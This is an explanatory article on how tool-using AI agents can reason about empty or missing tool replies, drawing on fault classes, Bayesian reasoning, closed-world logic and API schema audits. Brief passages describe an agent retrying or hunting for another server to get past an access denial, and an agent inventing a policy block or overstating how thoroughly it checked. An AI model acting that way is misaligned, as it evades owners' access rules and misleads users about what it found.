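# How tool-using AI agents can tell missing evidence from evidence of a prohibition

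## Background: tool calls, faults and refusals

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, which lets it look things up and take actions as well as write text. Each request it sends to that software is a tool call: a web search, a database query, a file read. Tool calls often bring back nothing usable, and the agent must then tell the person it is working for something about why. Suppose someone asks a customer-service agent whether a customer has any open complaints. The agent queries the complaints database and gets this reply:

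`{"status": 200, "data": []}`

The number 200 is the standard web code for success, and the empty brackets are a list with nothing in it. Several quite different situations could have produced the reply:

- The customer has no open complaints.
- The customer has complaints, but the list got lost or cut off on the way, and some program in between put an empty list in its place.
- The database misread the query. It took "open" to mean "opened today", for instance, and found no match.
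- The complaints exist, but the agent's account has no right to see them, so the database left them out and returned what remained.

What the agent should tell the person depends on which of these is true. If the customer has no complaints, the agent can say so. If the list got lost, the agent does not have the answer and should ask again. If an access rule removed the records, asking again won't help, and looking for another way to get them may be a breach. The rule is a prohibition if someone entitled to set it did so. An agent can mistake a lost reply for a prohibition, or treat a real prohibition as a glitch to work around.

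Engineers have long had names for the ways a reply can go missing or go wrong. The names come from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and depend on one another's replies. An agent and its tools form such a system, and most of the names apply to it. But they don't cover two of the four situations above, for a reason that will be important later.

### How an agent uses a tool

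*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic systems as combining reasoning by a language model, orchestration, tool calls and interaction with an outside environment. Orchestration is ordinary program code that runs the model in a loop. The code gives the model the user's question and a description of the available tools. The model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments such as a customer number. The code sends the call, waits for the reply and adds it to the text the model reads next. The model then writes either another tool call or an answer to the user.

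That pasted text is the only evidence the model has. A request may pass through a client library, a network, a gateway that routes requests, a web service and the database itself before it reaches the records. The model can detect a fault in any of these only if the fault changes the text.

A reply usually has two parts. The envelope carries the status of the call, here `"status": 200`, and the payload is the content, here `"data": []`. Different pieces of software often write the two parts. A web server may set the status to 200 because it received a well-formed request and sent a reply, which is little evidence that the content is right. A failure is signalled if the envelope marks it as a failure, as in `{"status": 503, "error": "database unavailable"}`, and silent if the envelope marks the call as a success.

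*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a silent failure found while stress-testing a gateway between applications and several model providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back. The later write erased the turn the earlier one had added. Every request returned 200, and latency, error rate and server health all looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because a separate test of how well the model kept to its assigned persona showed drops they could not explain.

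### Faults, errors and failures

Cristian (1991), in *Understanding Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, complained that one person's "failure" was another's "fault" and a third's "error". In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to write down a minimum set of concepts that specialists could agree on. They define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

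The misread query shows a fault, an error and a failure in order. The fault is a programmer's condition that matches complaints opened today instead of complaints still open. It lies dormant until someone runs the query. The error is the wrong, empty result that the database then holds in memory. The failure occurs when the database sends that result out.

The failure has not yet reached the person asking, though. Avižienis and colleagues point out that when a component fails, the resulting error is still internal to the larger system, and many errors never spread further. An agent that reports "no complaints" passes the failure on to the user, but it can prevent this if it notices something odd about the empty list and says that it could not establish whether there are complaints.

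The words "adjudged or hypothesized" mean that a fault is a cause somebody infers. When an agent explains why a result is missing, it is proposing a fault, and it can be wrong about the cause even if the result really is missing.

The literature uses "silent failure" in two ways. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure silent when a service delivers nothing, and unsignalled when no warning accompanies it. Pandey and Singh use "silent failure" for a call that returns 200 with a damaged payload. Their usage suits tool calls better, because an agent's software can detect a missing response more easily than a false success.

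### The fault classes

Each of Cristian's classes is a way a server can depart from its specification. The specification defines what the server should send back for every input and starting state, and within what time. A server is correct if it meets the specification.

An omission failure occurs when a server does not respond to an input. If the server then stays unresponsive until it restarts, it has suffered a crash failure. A timing failure occurs when a response has the right content but comes outside the specified interval, either too early or, more often, too late. Late responses are also called performance failures. A response failure occurs when the server responds incorrectly, either by returning the wrong value (a value failure) or by moving into the wrong internal state. Cristian gives the example of a search procedure that "finds" a key that nobody had put in the table. A complaints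 query that misses an existing record is the same kind of failure.

Omissions differ in whether the client is told of the failure and in which process is at fault. ISO/IEC (2017), in a working-group draft, notes that the client of a service that never delivers might wait forever or might get a notice that the service has failed. Blanton (2026), in a university lecture on distributed systems, separates send omission, where a process fails to send a message, from receive omission, where a process fails to receive or handle one, and warns that both may be impossible to tell apart from a message lost in transit. This division goes back to Vassos Hadzilacos, whose later report with Sam Toueg, *A Modular Approach to Fault-Tolerant Broadcasts and Related Problems* (1994), is a standard introduction to algorithms that keep working when processes fail.

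The widest class takes its name from a story. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, considered components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. They pictured generals camped around a city, who can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, while traitors among them may do anything they like. With ordinary messages, whose content is entirely up to the sender, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A single traitor is therefore enough to defeat two loyal generals. (With signed messages that nobody can forge, any number of traitors is manageable.)

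The three-general case is similar to the problem of the empty list. A lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, then hears from a fellow lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". The fellow lieutenant may be lying, or the commander may be a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both situations, so can't tell from the messages which one is true.

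*Failure modes in distributed systems* (Videla, 2013) describes how the classes of failure nest. Every fail-stop failure (a crash that other machines can detect) is a crash failure, every crash failure is an omission failure, every omission failure is a performance failure, and every performance failure is a Byzantine failure. Videla places a narrower class just inside the Byzantine class, for failures that authentication can expose.

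Parts of the chain depend on definitions. An omission counts as a performance failure only if a reply that never comes counts as infinitely late, and Cristian classes omission and performance failures separately. Cristian also observes that a crash is not always just an omission failure, because a server that loses some or all of its memory in the crash can restart and answer from the wrong state. Only the Byzantine class includes value failures, since a wrong answer that arrives on time is neither late nor missing.

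The classes are useful because the right response to a failure depends on which classes are possible. In Cristian's example, a link takes at most time *d* to carry a request, and the server needs at most time *p* to receive it, process it and reply. If the link and the server can lose messages but never delay them, no reply will come after 2(*d* + *p*), so a client that has received none by then can send another request. If they can also be slow, the old reply may still arrive after the client has sent the new request. The client then needs something like a sequence number to avoid mistaking the old reply for a reply to the new request.

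Cristian calls the set of failures that a designer must expect from a server the server's failure semantics. A server with a narrower set is easier to work with but more expensive to build. Cristian adds that a program that depends on a server with arbitrary failures will probably have arbitrary failures itself, unless it can check the results. This also applies to an agent that copies its answer from a payload.

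### The classes applied to a tool call

Here is how each class might look to the agent that asked about open complaints.

| Class | What goes wrong | What the agent might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The complaints service has stopped, and every call fails until someone restarts it | `connection refused` |
| Omission | The service is running, but its reply to this call never comes | `{"status": 504, "error": "no response from complaints service"}` |
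| Timing | A late reply about another customer turns up while the agent is waiting for this one | `{"status": 200, "request": 17, "data": []}`, when the agent's current request is number 18 |
| Value (response) | The query matches complaints opened today, where it should match complaints still open | `{"status": 200, "data": []}`, for a customer with two open complaints |
| Byzantine | Two copies of the database disagree, and callers get different answers to the same query | `{"status": 200, "data": []}`, while a second agent receives complaint C-1041 |

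The crash and the omission are signalled in these examples, but they may not be in other cases. The value and Byzantine rows show silent corruption, in which a reply looks valid but its content is wrong. The timing fault is nearly as hard to detect, because the only clue is the request number, and many tools do not send one.

A failure can also change class as it moves up through the layers. In Cristian's networking example, noise on a line flips two bits of a message, which is a value failure. The next layer up detects the damage with an error-detecting code and discards the message. The layers above that never receive the message, so the value failure has become an omission. The same can happen to the complaints. If a record contains a damaged character, the client library cannot parse the record and drops it. If that was the only record, the model receives `[]`.

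Lamport and colleagues build a substitution of this kind into their own algorithm. They assume that a receiver can detect the absence of a message, and a lieutenant who gets no order acts as if the order were "retreat". This is harmless in their setting because the generals only need to agree, which a shared default lets them do, and no lieutenant has to explain the retreat afterwards. An agent does have to explain its actions. Once a program has replaced a missing reply with an empty list, the model can no longer detect the absence, so the assumption that made the default safe no longer holds.

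### Two outcomes that are not faults

Now suppose the customer really has no open complaints. The database searched the right records for the right thing and returned an empty list, as its specification requires. This is a genuine negative, a correct reply that the thing sought is not there. The server is correct by Cristian's test, and none of the fault classes applies.

Suppose instead that the agent's account may not read complaints, and the database answers `{"status": 403, "error": "this role may not read complaints"}`. This is a denial, a reply in which a system enforces a prohibition. The user has again received no complaints, and the tool has worked as its owners intended. The definitions of Avižienis and colleagues support this reading, because they define security as a composite that includes confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure, and availability "for authorized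 actions only". By those definitions, the database would have failed if it had shown the records to this account. They draw a similar distinction for whole systems between an outage, which results from a failure, and a shutdown, which is an intentional halt by someone with the authority to order it.

A list of what can happen to a tool call therefore needs two entries besides the five fault classes: the genuine negative and the denial. They belong there because the same response does not suit every outcome. The standard remedy for a fault is to mask it, and Cristian's examples of masking are calling the server again or calling a redundant server that offers the same service. This is sound engineering for a lost reply, but it wastes a little time after a genuine negative. An agent that had only the fault classes would have no reason to hold back after a denial, when calling repeatedly and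 searching for another server that will hand over the records amount to trying to get round the rule.

The line between denials and faults is not always clear. A hidden denial looks like an ordinary empty result, as in the last of the four explanations for the empty list. Sometimes designers intend this, because even the existence of a complaint may be confidential. But Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, and they recognise specification faults, where a service meets its specification but users still find the result unacceptable. A designer who returned an empty list only for convenience, and so led an agent to report that a customer had no complaints, arguably introduced such a fault. They acknowledge that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and this seems to be an example.

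Permissions can also be set wrongly. Suppose an administrator means to give the agent access but ticks the wrong box. The database will refuse, and its reply will look like any other denial, even though nobody with the authority to make the rule wanted it. Avižienis and colleagues classify such wrong settings, including ones that affect security, as configuration faults. The agent usually can't tell the mistake from a deliberate rule, but the administrator can.

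An agent can mistake an expired login for a policy against access. Software often proves its identity with a token, a temporary credential that it must renew. Shah and colleagues found that failed requests involving authentication were strongly associated with fragile renewal code that mishandled the expiry of credentials. The reply to such a request may well contain the word "unauthorised" even though the only problem is a lapsed login.

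### Fault models for language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 apply the older classes to systems built on language models, and the classes fit the software around the model best. Pandey and Singh sort failures by the layer where they begin, from the network at the bottom to cost controls at the top, and by whether they are loud or silent. Engineers knew some of these failures, such as synchronized retries, well before language models. In one of Pandey and Singh's tests, a provider returned a brief error and 100 agents running in parallel all retried at the same fixed interval. The repeated surges kept hitting the provider's rate limit until a quarter of the requests had failed permanently.

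Pandey and Singh's main conclusion is that the most severe failures are silent. This is plausible, but it is based on a catalogue of five failures, two of them silent. In both silent failures, the model worked properly. In one, it wrote from a history with missing turns, and in the other, the gateway scrambled its tool calls after it had produced them. One of the catalogue's five layers, "model behavior", has no entries because they could not document any case there to the standard they had set.

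Shah and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 13,602 issue reports and code changes from 40 open-source agent projects. They analysed a sample of 385 faults by hand and identified 34 types. The most common root cause was mismatched data formats, at 28.0%, followed by drift in the outside packages on which a project depends, at 21.9%. They interpreted both as mismatches between what a model generates, which varies from run to run, and the fixed formats that other software expects. They also found that weak error handling and thin logs obscured many faults and their causes. The sample probably understates this problem because it consists of closed issues and merged fixes, so somebody had noticed every fault in it. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners. Most said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, but some asked to add semantic failures, in which the software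 runs but the meaning is wrong.

The older fault models fit semantic failures badly. Cristian's definitions need a specification that defines the correct response to every input, and nobody has such a specification for a language model. A language model can read a correct tool reply and still write something false, even when every component is running as designed.

One approach is to widen the Byzantine class to include the model as well. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that exchange answers and try to converge on a correct one. It calls an agent Byzantine if it sends its neighbours unreliable information in at least one round. This includes "adversarial" agents, which break the protocol, and "faulty" agents, which follow it but give wrong answers because of internal errors, uncertainty or limited ability.

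This definition is reasonable for Lee and colleagues' purpose, since an agent that receives a wrong answer cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie. In their experiments, they assigned the labels by model. On a set of 30 commonsense questions, the "faulty" agents ran GPT-4o and were right 72% to 77% of the time before any exchange, while the "reliable" agents ran GPT-5 and were right 83% to 85% of the time. Read literally, though, the definition would make the GPT-5 agents Byzantine too whenever they passed on a wrong answer. A category that includes every model that is ever wrong does little to explain what happened to a particular tool call.

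In *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, He and Yu (2026) add new classes of fault instead of stretching an existing one. They study copies of an agent that jointly run computer infrastructure. Each copy holds a log of evidence, which nobody may alter, and a set of beliefs that the model derives from the log. Their list of faults includes crashes and stale evidence, where a copy reads an out-of-date log. It also includes faults on the model's side, such as a hallucinated premise, which is a proposition with no supporting evidence in the log, and a poisoned belief, which is a wrong or unchecked belief that spreads to other copies. He and Yu have tested their design only in simulation, so the list is a proposal about what can go wrong and doesn't show how often it does.

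Separating evidence from belief is still useful for the complaints query. Suppose the customer has no complaints, the database correctly returns an empty list, and the agent tells the user that company policy prevents it from viewing complaints. Nothing has crashed, no message has been lost, the payload is correct, and no access rule exists. In He and Yu's terms, the log contains one accurate reply, and the policy is a hallucinated premise.

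## What a missing or empty reply can prove

### Silence and timeouts

Some tool calls return nothing, not even an empty list. The agent should give up if the complaints service has crashed, but wait if the service is only slow. Cristian's client could draw a conclusion from silence because the link and the server had known maximum delays. An agent that calls a service over the internet usually has no such guarantee, so it can't tell a crash from a delay, however long it waits.

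In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) showed that no protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one process might stop without warning. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all of them must settle on the same value. In an asynchronous system, there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs. The processes also have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. The result holds even though the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

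The proof depends on states that Fischer and colleagues call bivalent, from which the system could still reach either decision. Some starting state must be bivalent. If none were, there would be two starting states that differed only in the value held by one process, *p*, where one always led to 0 and the other always led to 1. But the other processes must be able to decide without *p*, in case it is dead. If they receive no messages from *p*, they can run identically from both states and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any bivalent state, the next message in line can be delivered in a way that keeps the system bivalent. Unlucky delays can make this happen forever, so that every message arrives but the processes never decide.

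Their model also has a form of empty reply. A process that checks for messages may get a special null marker even when a message is waiting for it, so the marker doesn't prove that nobody has sent anything.

Fischer and colleagues added that their result does not rule out solving such problems in practice. They took it to show a need for more realistic assumptions about timing. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) kept the asynchronous model but gave each process a failure detector, which lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The detector can be wrong, and it can later remove a process from the list.

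Chandra and Toueg judge detectors by two properties. Completeness requires a detector to suspect, eventually, every process that really has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it may suspect processes that are still running. Either property is easy to get alone, since a detector that suspects everything is complete and a detector that suspects nothing is accurate. The difficulty is to have both, and in most real systems the compromise between them is the length of a timeout. An agent that waits five seconds will learn of a crash quickly, but it will also give up on a healthy service that takes six seconds when busy. An agent that waits five minutes will seldom make that mistake, but every crash will cost it five minutes. (Strictly speaking, the longer timeout is still complete, because it only delays detection.)

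A process can adjust its own timeout. In a scheme that Chandra and Toueg outline, every process regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. If process *p* hears nothing from *q* before the timeout, it suspects that *q* has failed. If a message from *q* then arrives, *p* drops the suspicion and waits longer next time. In a fully asynchronous system, false suspicions can recur forever, because a message can always take longer than the latest timeout. In many practical systems the timeouts eventually become long enough, and false suspicions only need to stop for long enough to finish the work.

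A fallible detector is tolerable because the algorithms built on it never treat a suspicion as a fact. If the detector keeps making mistakes, the processes may fail to decide, but they will never decide on different values. An agent can similarly treat a timeout as a good enough reason to stop waiting. It can then tell the user that the complaints service did not reply within 30 seconds, which is true whatever the cause. The timeout doesn't establish that the service is down, and it is much weaker evidence that there are no complaints.

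The caution matters most when a call changes something. Suppose the agent files a new complaint for the customer and gets no reply. The service may have recorded the complaint before the reply got lost, in which case filing it again would create a duplicate. Isis, a system that Chandra and Toueg mention, resolved such doubts by forcing any process it wrongly suspected of having crashed to crash. An agent rarely has that power over its tools.

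### The probabilities behind an empty reply

An empty list is better evidence than silence, since some piece of software must have been working to send it. How much it proves depends on how often each possible cause would produce one. Bayes' rule states the relation:

P(cause | empty) ∝ P(cause) × P(empty | cause)

P(cause) is the prior, the probability of a cause before the reply arrives. P(empty | cause) is the probability of an empty reply if that cause is at work. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two numbers for each cause, then divide each product by the sum of the products to make the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior, P(cause | empty), the probability of that cause given the empty reply.

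Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 0.60 for a genuine negative, 0.30 for a fault and 0.10 for a prohibition. (The case where the customer has complaints and the tool returns them correctly is left out because it never produces an empty list.) A genuine negative always gives an empty list. Half of the faults do, and the other half give an error message. The tool normally returns a 403 code and an explanation when it denies a request, but one denial in twenty comes back as an empty list.

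| Cause | Prior | Chance of an empty reply | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine negative | 0.60 | 1 | 0.600 | 79.5% |
| Fault | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Prohibition | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.7% |

The probability of a prohibition has fallen from 10% to under 1%. If a tool usually returns a 403 when access is prohibited, an empty reply from it is evidence against a prohibition. An agent that sees this empty list and tells the user that company policy blocks access is giving the least likely of the three explanations.

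Now suppose that the tool always hides its denials as empty lists. The chance of an empty reply under a prohibition rises from 0.05 to 1, and the posteriors become 70.6% for a genuine negative, 17.6% for a fault and 11.8% for a prohibition. A prohibition is now a serious possibility, but the reply has made it only slightly more likely than it was beforehand. The reply also doesn't help distinguish a prohibition from a genuine negative. Both always produce an empty list, so a genuine negative remains six times as likely as a prohibition. Even in this case, an agent that asserted a prohibition would be wrong about seven times in eight. The agent would be right to tell the user instead that it cannot rule one out.

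The priors also matter. Suppose the user has a letter from last week acknowledging the customer's complaint. That might cut the prior for a genuine negative to 0.10 and raise the priors for a fault and a prohibition to 0.675 and 0.225, keeping their ratio the same. With a tool that announces its denials, the posteriors are then 22.3% for a genuine negative, 75.2% for a fault and 2.5% for a prohibition. The same empty list that supported "no complaints" for an unknown customer is now more likely to be the result of a fault.

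An agent will seldom have good figures for any of this. The most useful one is probably how often the tool hides its denials, since changing that figure alone raised the probability of a prohibition from 0.7% to 11.8% in the first example. The tool's developers should know it.

### Repeating the query and testing the tool

An agent that doubts an empty reply can ask again, which helps if the fault is intermittent. Suppose a fault has an independent 0.5 chance of emptying each reply, while the other two causes behave the same way every time. The probability of a fault then drops from 19.9% to 11.0% after a second empty reply, and to 5.8% after a third.

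But suppose the fault is the misread query from the opening example. The database will take "open" to mean "opened today" every time. Once the first reply has come back empty, the second will be empty too, whatever the cause. It therefore adds no information, and the probability of a fault stays at 19.9% however many times the agent repeats the query. An agent that has sent the same query five times may report that it checked thoroughly when it has in effect checked only once.

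A better use of the second call is a positive control, a query whose answer is known to exist. If the agent knows of another customer with an open complaint, it can run the same query for that customer. An empty list would show that the query or the tool is broken. Suppose the control exposes nine in ten of the faults that would have emptied the first reply. The chance that a fault empties the first reply and still lets the control pass is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A successful control therefore does more than two repetitions of the first query, changing the posteriors in the original example to 96.8% for a genuine negative, 2.4% for a fault and 0.8% for a prohibition.

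The control has to be well chosen, though. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* (2026), an essay by a developer, describes an agent checking whether an event had taken place. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results and wrongly reported that the event had never happened. One query had put a person's display name into a field that needed an ID, and the search service returned an empty result instead of an error. Another query returned so much text that the output went into a separate file, which the agent never opened. The agent had also run a control query that worked, but that query did not use the broken filter.

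The essay recommends testing an empty result by searching for a known record under the same restrictions as the original search. Its example uses a collection of four messages. A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January returns nothing. The agent then searches for "beta" in the same channel on the same date, where one message is known to contain it. If that message comes back, the channel and date filters both work. Finding "alpha" in another channel would have shown only that the search engine was running.

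A good control for the complaints query is a customer whose complaint has been open since last month. If the database mistakenly returns only complaints opened today, that complaint will be missing from the results, which exposes the mistake. A customer who complained this morning would make a bad control, because the database would return that complaint and the test would pass despite the mistake.

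Even a good control cannot rule out every cause of an empty reply. According to the essay, a passing control tests the search path but does not prove that the collection is complete. An index may lag behind its source, for instance, or leave out replies within a thread. The control will also pass, and a denial will stay hidden, if the agent may read the control customer's complaints but not this customer's. With the illustrative numbers and a tool that always hides its denials, a passing control cuts the probability of a fault to 2.1% but raises that of a prohibition to 14.0%, because it has largely ruled out a competing explanation. Detecting a hidden denial takes a different comparison, such as asking someone with wider access to run the same query.

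### Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Scientists and others often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, this conflicts with the calculations above, in which an empty list raised the probability that there were no complaints. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, sets out the general argument. Let *H* be a hypothesis and *E* an observation that would make it more probable. The probability of *H* before anyone looks is a weighted average of its probability if *E* turns up and its probability if *E* does not:

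P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability of *H* before checking for *E* is a weighted average of its probability after seeing *E* and its probability after failing to see *E*. If seeing *E* would raise the probability of *H*, failing to see *E* must lower it.

Finding no evidence that something existed may lower the probability that it did by very little. Suppose a species had only a 1% chance of leaving a fossil that someone would find. The chance of finding no fossil is then 99% if the species existed and 100% if it did not, so finding none should lower a 50% belief that it existed to about 49.7%. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right to the extent that, in ordinary conversation, "that isn't evidence" fairly describes such a small change.

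Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to what logic textbooks call the argument from ignorance. The textbooks treat it as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". But people also say that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects, and after proper trials this is a reasonable thing to say. Hahn and colleagues explain the difference with two properties of a test. Sensitivity, *n*, is the chance that the test detects something that is there. Selectivity, *l*, is the chance that it stays negative if nothing is there. With a prior *h* that the thing is there, the probability that it is absent after a negative result is

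l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

A query that can miss records but rarely returns false ones has high selectivity and lower sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.8, the selectivity is 0.99 and the prior is 0.5 (again, illustrative numbers). If the query returns a complaint, the probability that the customer has one is 98.8%. If it returns nothing, the probability that the customer has none is 83.2%. Hahn and colleagues show that, from an even prior, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. They say that many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions. A positive control bears on *n* because it gives the agent grounds to believe that the query would have found a complaint if one existed.

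On this account, the ghost argument fails because nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) stress in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the argument's logical form is not the problem, since other arguments of the same form can be convincing.

How much a missing entry proves also depends on whether the source is complete. Hahn and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who asks whether the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. If the timetable does not list Hatfield, a traveller can conclude that the train does not stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. Philosophers call this completeness epistemic closure, and Hahn and colleagues argue that it comes in degrees. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith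 "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but it means he is coming if everybody has. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

In a study of whether people reason this way, 72 students rated arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. In all four settings, they found arguments from what a source left out weaker than the direct positive argument, and how much weaker depended on the source. These ratings measure what people find convincing, while the case for the formula rests on the mathematics. Still, they suggest that a user who hears "I found nothing" will want to know where the agent looked.

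Some philosophers think the probabilistic account leaves something out. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts only when an investigator had strongly expected to find evidence. Researchers who study the distant past appeal to absences even though they rarely have such expectations. Brewer argues that an absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether the evidence could have survived. This seems compatible with Bayes' rule, which gives the agent a degree of belief but doesn't determine what to investigate next. An agent whose empty result is weak evidence has a good reason to test its filter.

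*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* raises a different objection to the usual account, which accepts an argument from ignorance if we would know the claim were it true. The paper argues that some good arguments from ignorance do not need this condition. An acquittal may be an example. A court that lacks proof of guilt must acquit, even if a guilty defendant could easily have left no proof, because it is following a rule about what to do under uncertainty. Its verdict does not depend on innocence being probable. The probabilistic account works well for questions of fact, such as whether the customer has complaints. But whether an agent may act when nobody has stated a rule is partly a question about what to do under uncertainty, and no probability calculation will settle it.

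### "Not known" and "known not"

Most databases treat anything they do not contain as false, rather than assigning it a probability. If a customer has no complaint on record, for example, the database treats the customer as having made none. This practice is called the closed-world assumption, and Raymond Reiter analysed it in a 1978 paper, *On Closed World Data Bases*.

Prolog, a programming language based on logic, reaches negative conclusions in a similar way. According to *Negation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Halle, Prolog tries to prove *A* and counts *not A* as proven if the attempt fails. This is called negation as failure, and Keith Clark analysed it in another 1978 paper. These conclusions are provisional, unlike those in classical logic, where a new premise never removes a conclusion. If a Prolog program concludes that a customer has no complaints and someone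 then adds one, the program no longer reaches that conclusion.

This works well as long as the records are complete. If they are not, the program cannot represent the gap, because it treats every statement as either true or false. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, regarded this inability to deal directly with incomplete information as an important limitation of logic programming. They kept negation as failure and added a second kind of negation. In the notation of Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner's 2009 tutorial, *Answer Set Programming*, `not a` means that the program cannot derive *a*, and `−a` means that it can establish that *a* is false. If it can derive neither *a* nor `−a`, then *a* is unknown.

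An example that Eiter and colleagues credit to the computer scientist John McCarthy shows why the difference matters. An agent at a railway crossing has to cross if no train is approaching. A programmer could write the rule in either of these ways, slightly simplified here:

`walk ← at_crossing, not train_approaches`

`walk ← at_crossing, −train_approaches`

With `not`, the agent walks whenever it has no information about a train, even if that is because its view is blocked. With `−`, it walks only if it can establish that the line is clear, so it stays where it is when its view is blocked. Eiter and colleagues prefer the stricter rule for the crossing because an unnoticed train could be devastating.

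The stricter rule isn't always better. Suppose a company wants to send a satisfaction survey to customers who have no open complaints. The agent can rely on `not`, because occasionally surveying someone with a complaint does little harm. But if the agent is deleting the records of customers with no open complaints, it should require `−`, because a mistake could destroy evidence in a live dispute.

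A programmer who is confident that the complaints table is complete can move from one negation to the other with an explicit rule:

`−open_complaint(C) ← customer(C), not open_complaint(C)`

The rule makes the closed-world assumption only for complaints. An agent that reads `[]` and reports "this customer has no open complaints" is applying the same rule, usually without any sign that it has considered whether the rule holds. It does not hold if a fault has dropped records on the way or access controls have removed them. It also covers only the question that the table answers. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* describes two articles, nearly deleted as duplicates of published work, that did not appear in a listing of 454 published posts. A complete listing could prove that they were not published at that moment, but not that they had never been public, and one of the drafts described an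 accidental release.

An agent can also use the two negations together to choose a tool. Eiter and colleagues give a small program that picks between two online indexes of scientific papers. It assumes that a site is up unless it has established that the site is down, so it doesn't abandon the preferred index merely because it lacks information about it. It queries the second index only if it has established that the first is down, and raises an error flag if both are down.

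None of these rules justifies inferring a prohibition from an empty list. That inference needs a separate premise about the policy, which `[]` does not supply.

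## How tool interfaces hide the reason for a missing result

When an agent gets an empty list with no explanation, software between the records and the model has usually discarded the explanation or never produced one. This can happen in the service that holds the records, the code that connects it to the agent, or the agent's own software. Most of these losses are accidental, but the owner of the records may also hide the reason on purpose so that people without permission can't learn that a record exists.

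### Queries that the service does not recognise

Suppose the complaints database labels each complaint `active` or `closed`. The agent knows that the tool has a status filter but doesn't know the labels, so it asks for complaints with the status `open`. No complaint has that label, so the database returns an empty list marked as a success, as it would for a customer who had never complained.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found commercial services that behave this way. They sent four queries to a people-search service, changing only the filters for seniority and company size. All four replies had status 200 and no error message.

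| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

The service's term for a vice president is `vp`, so `vice_president` matches nobody. An agent could easily take the zero to mean that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The size filter needs a comma between its two numbers, and the service ignores a range written with a hyphen, so the third query finds as many people as the query with no size filter. Li and colleagues think an ignored filter is the more dangerous failure. A careful reader might question a zero, but 160,884 results look fine.

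Software can catch these mistakes only if the service's publisher states the rules in a form that a program can read. An API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, often comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters a caller can set. If the schema lists the permitted values for seniority, a program can reject `vice_president` before the query runs. If the schema defines seniority only as text, and the permitted values appear in the written documentation or nowhere, a program can't use the schema to catch the mistake.

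Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of permitted values, and 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check, such as a list, a format or a numeric limit. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared in prose but not in the schema.

Many of the other 85% of parameters, such as a person's name, have no fixed set of values, so they aren't necessarily defective. Only 0.3% of the parameters had a fixed set of values that the publisher described in prose but left out of the schema, compared with 2.4% in a smaller collection of commercial tools. Li and colleagues suggest that the public figure is lower because programs generate many public descriptions from source code that already contains the list. If so, the omission may be more common in descriptions that people write by hand for agents.

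### The three-call probe

A single reply cannot show whether a service ignored a filter, so Li and colleagues compared three calls:

- Call C is a base query without the filter. They sent it twice, to see how much the results varied on their own.
- Call A is the same query with a valid value for the filter.
- Call B is the same query with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different format.

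They then compared the number of results and the identities of the first five. If the service or the software in front of it rejected B, they counted an honest error. If B matched A, the service had interpreted the altered value correctly. If B came back empty and A did not, the service had failed silently. If B matched C, the service had silently dropped the filter. Any other result meant it had silently given the value some other meaning. In the company-size example, A finds 28,417 people, while B and C both find 160,884, so the service dropped the filter.

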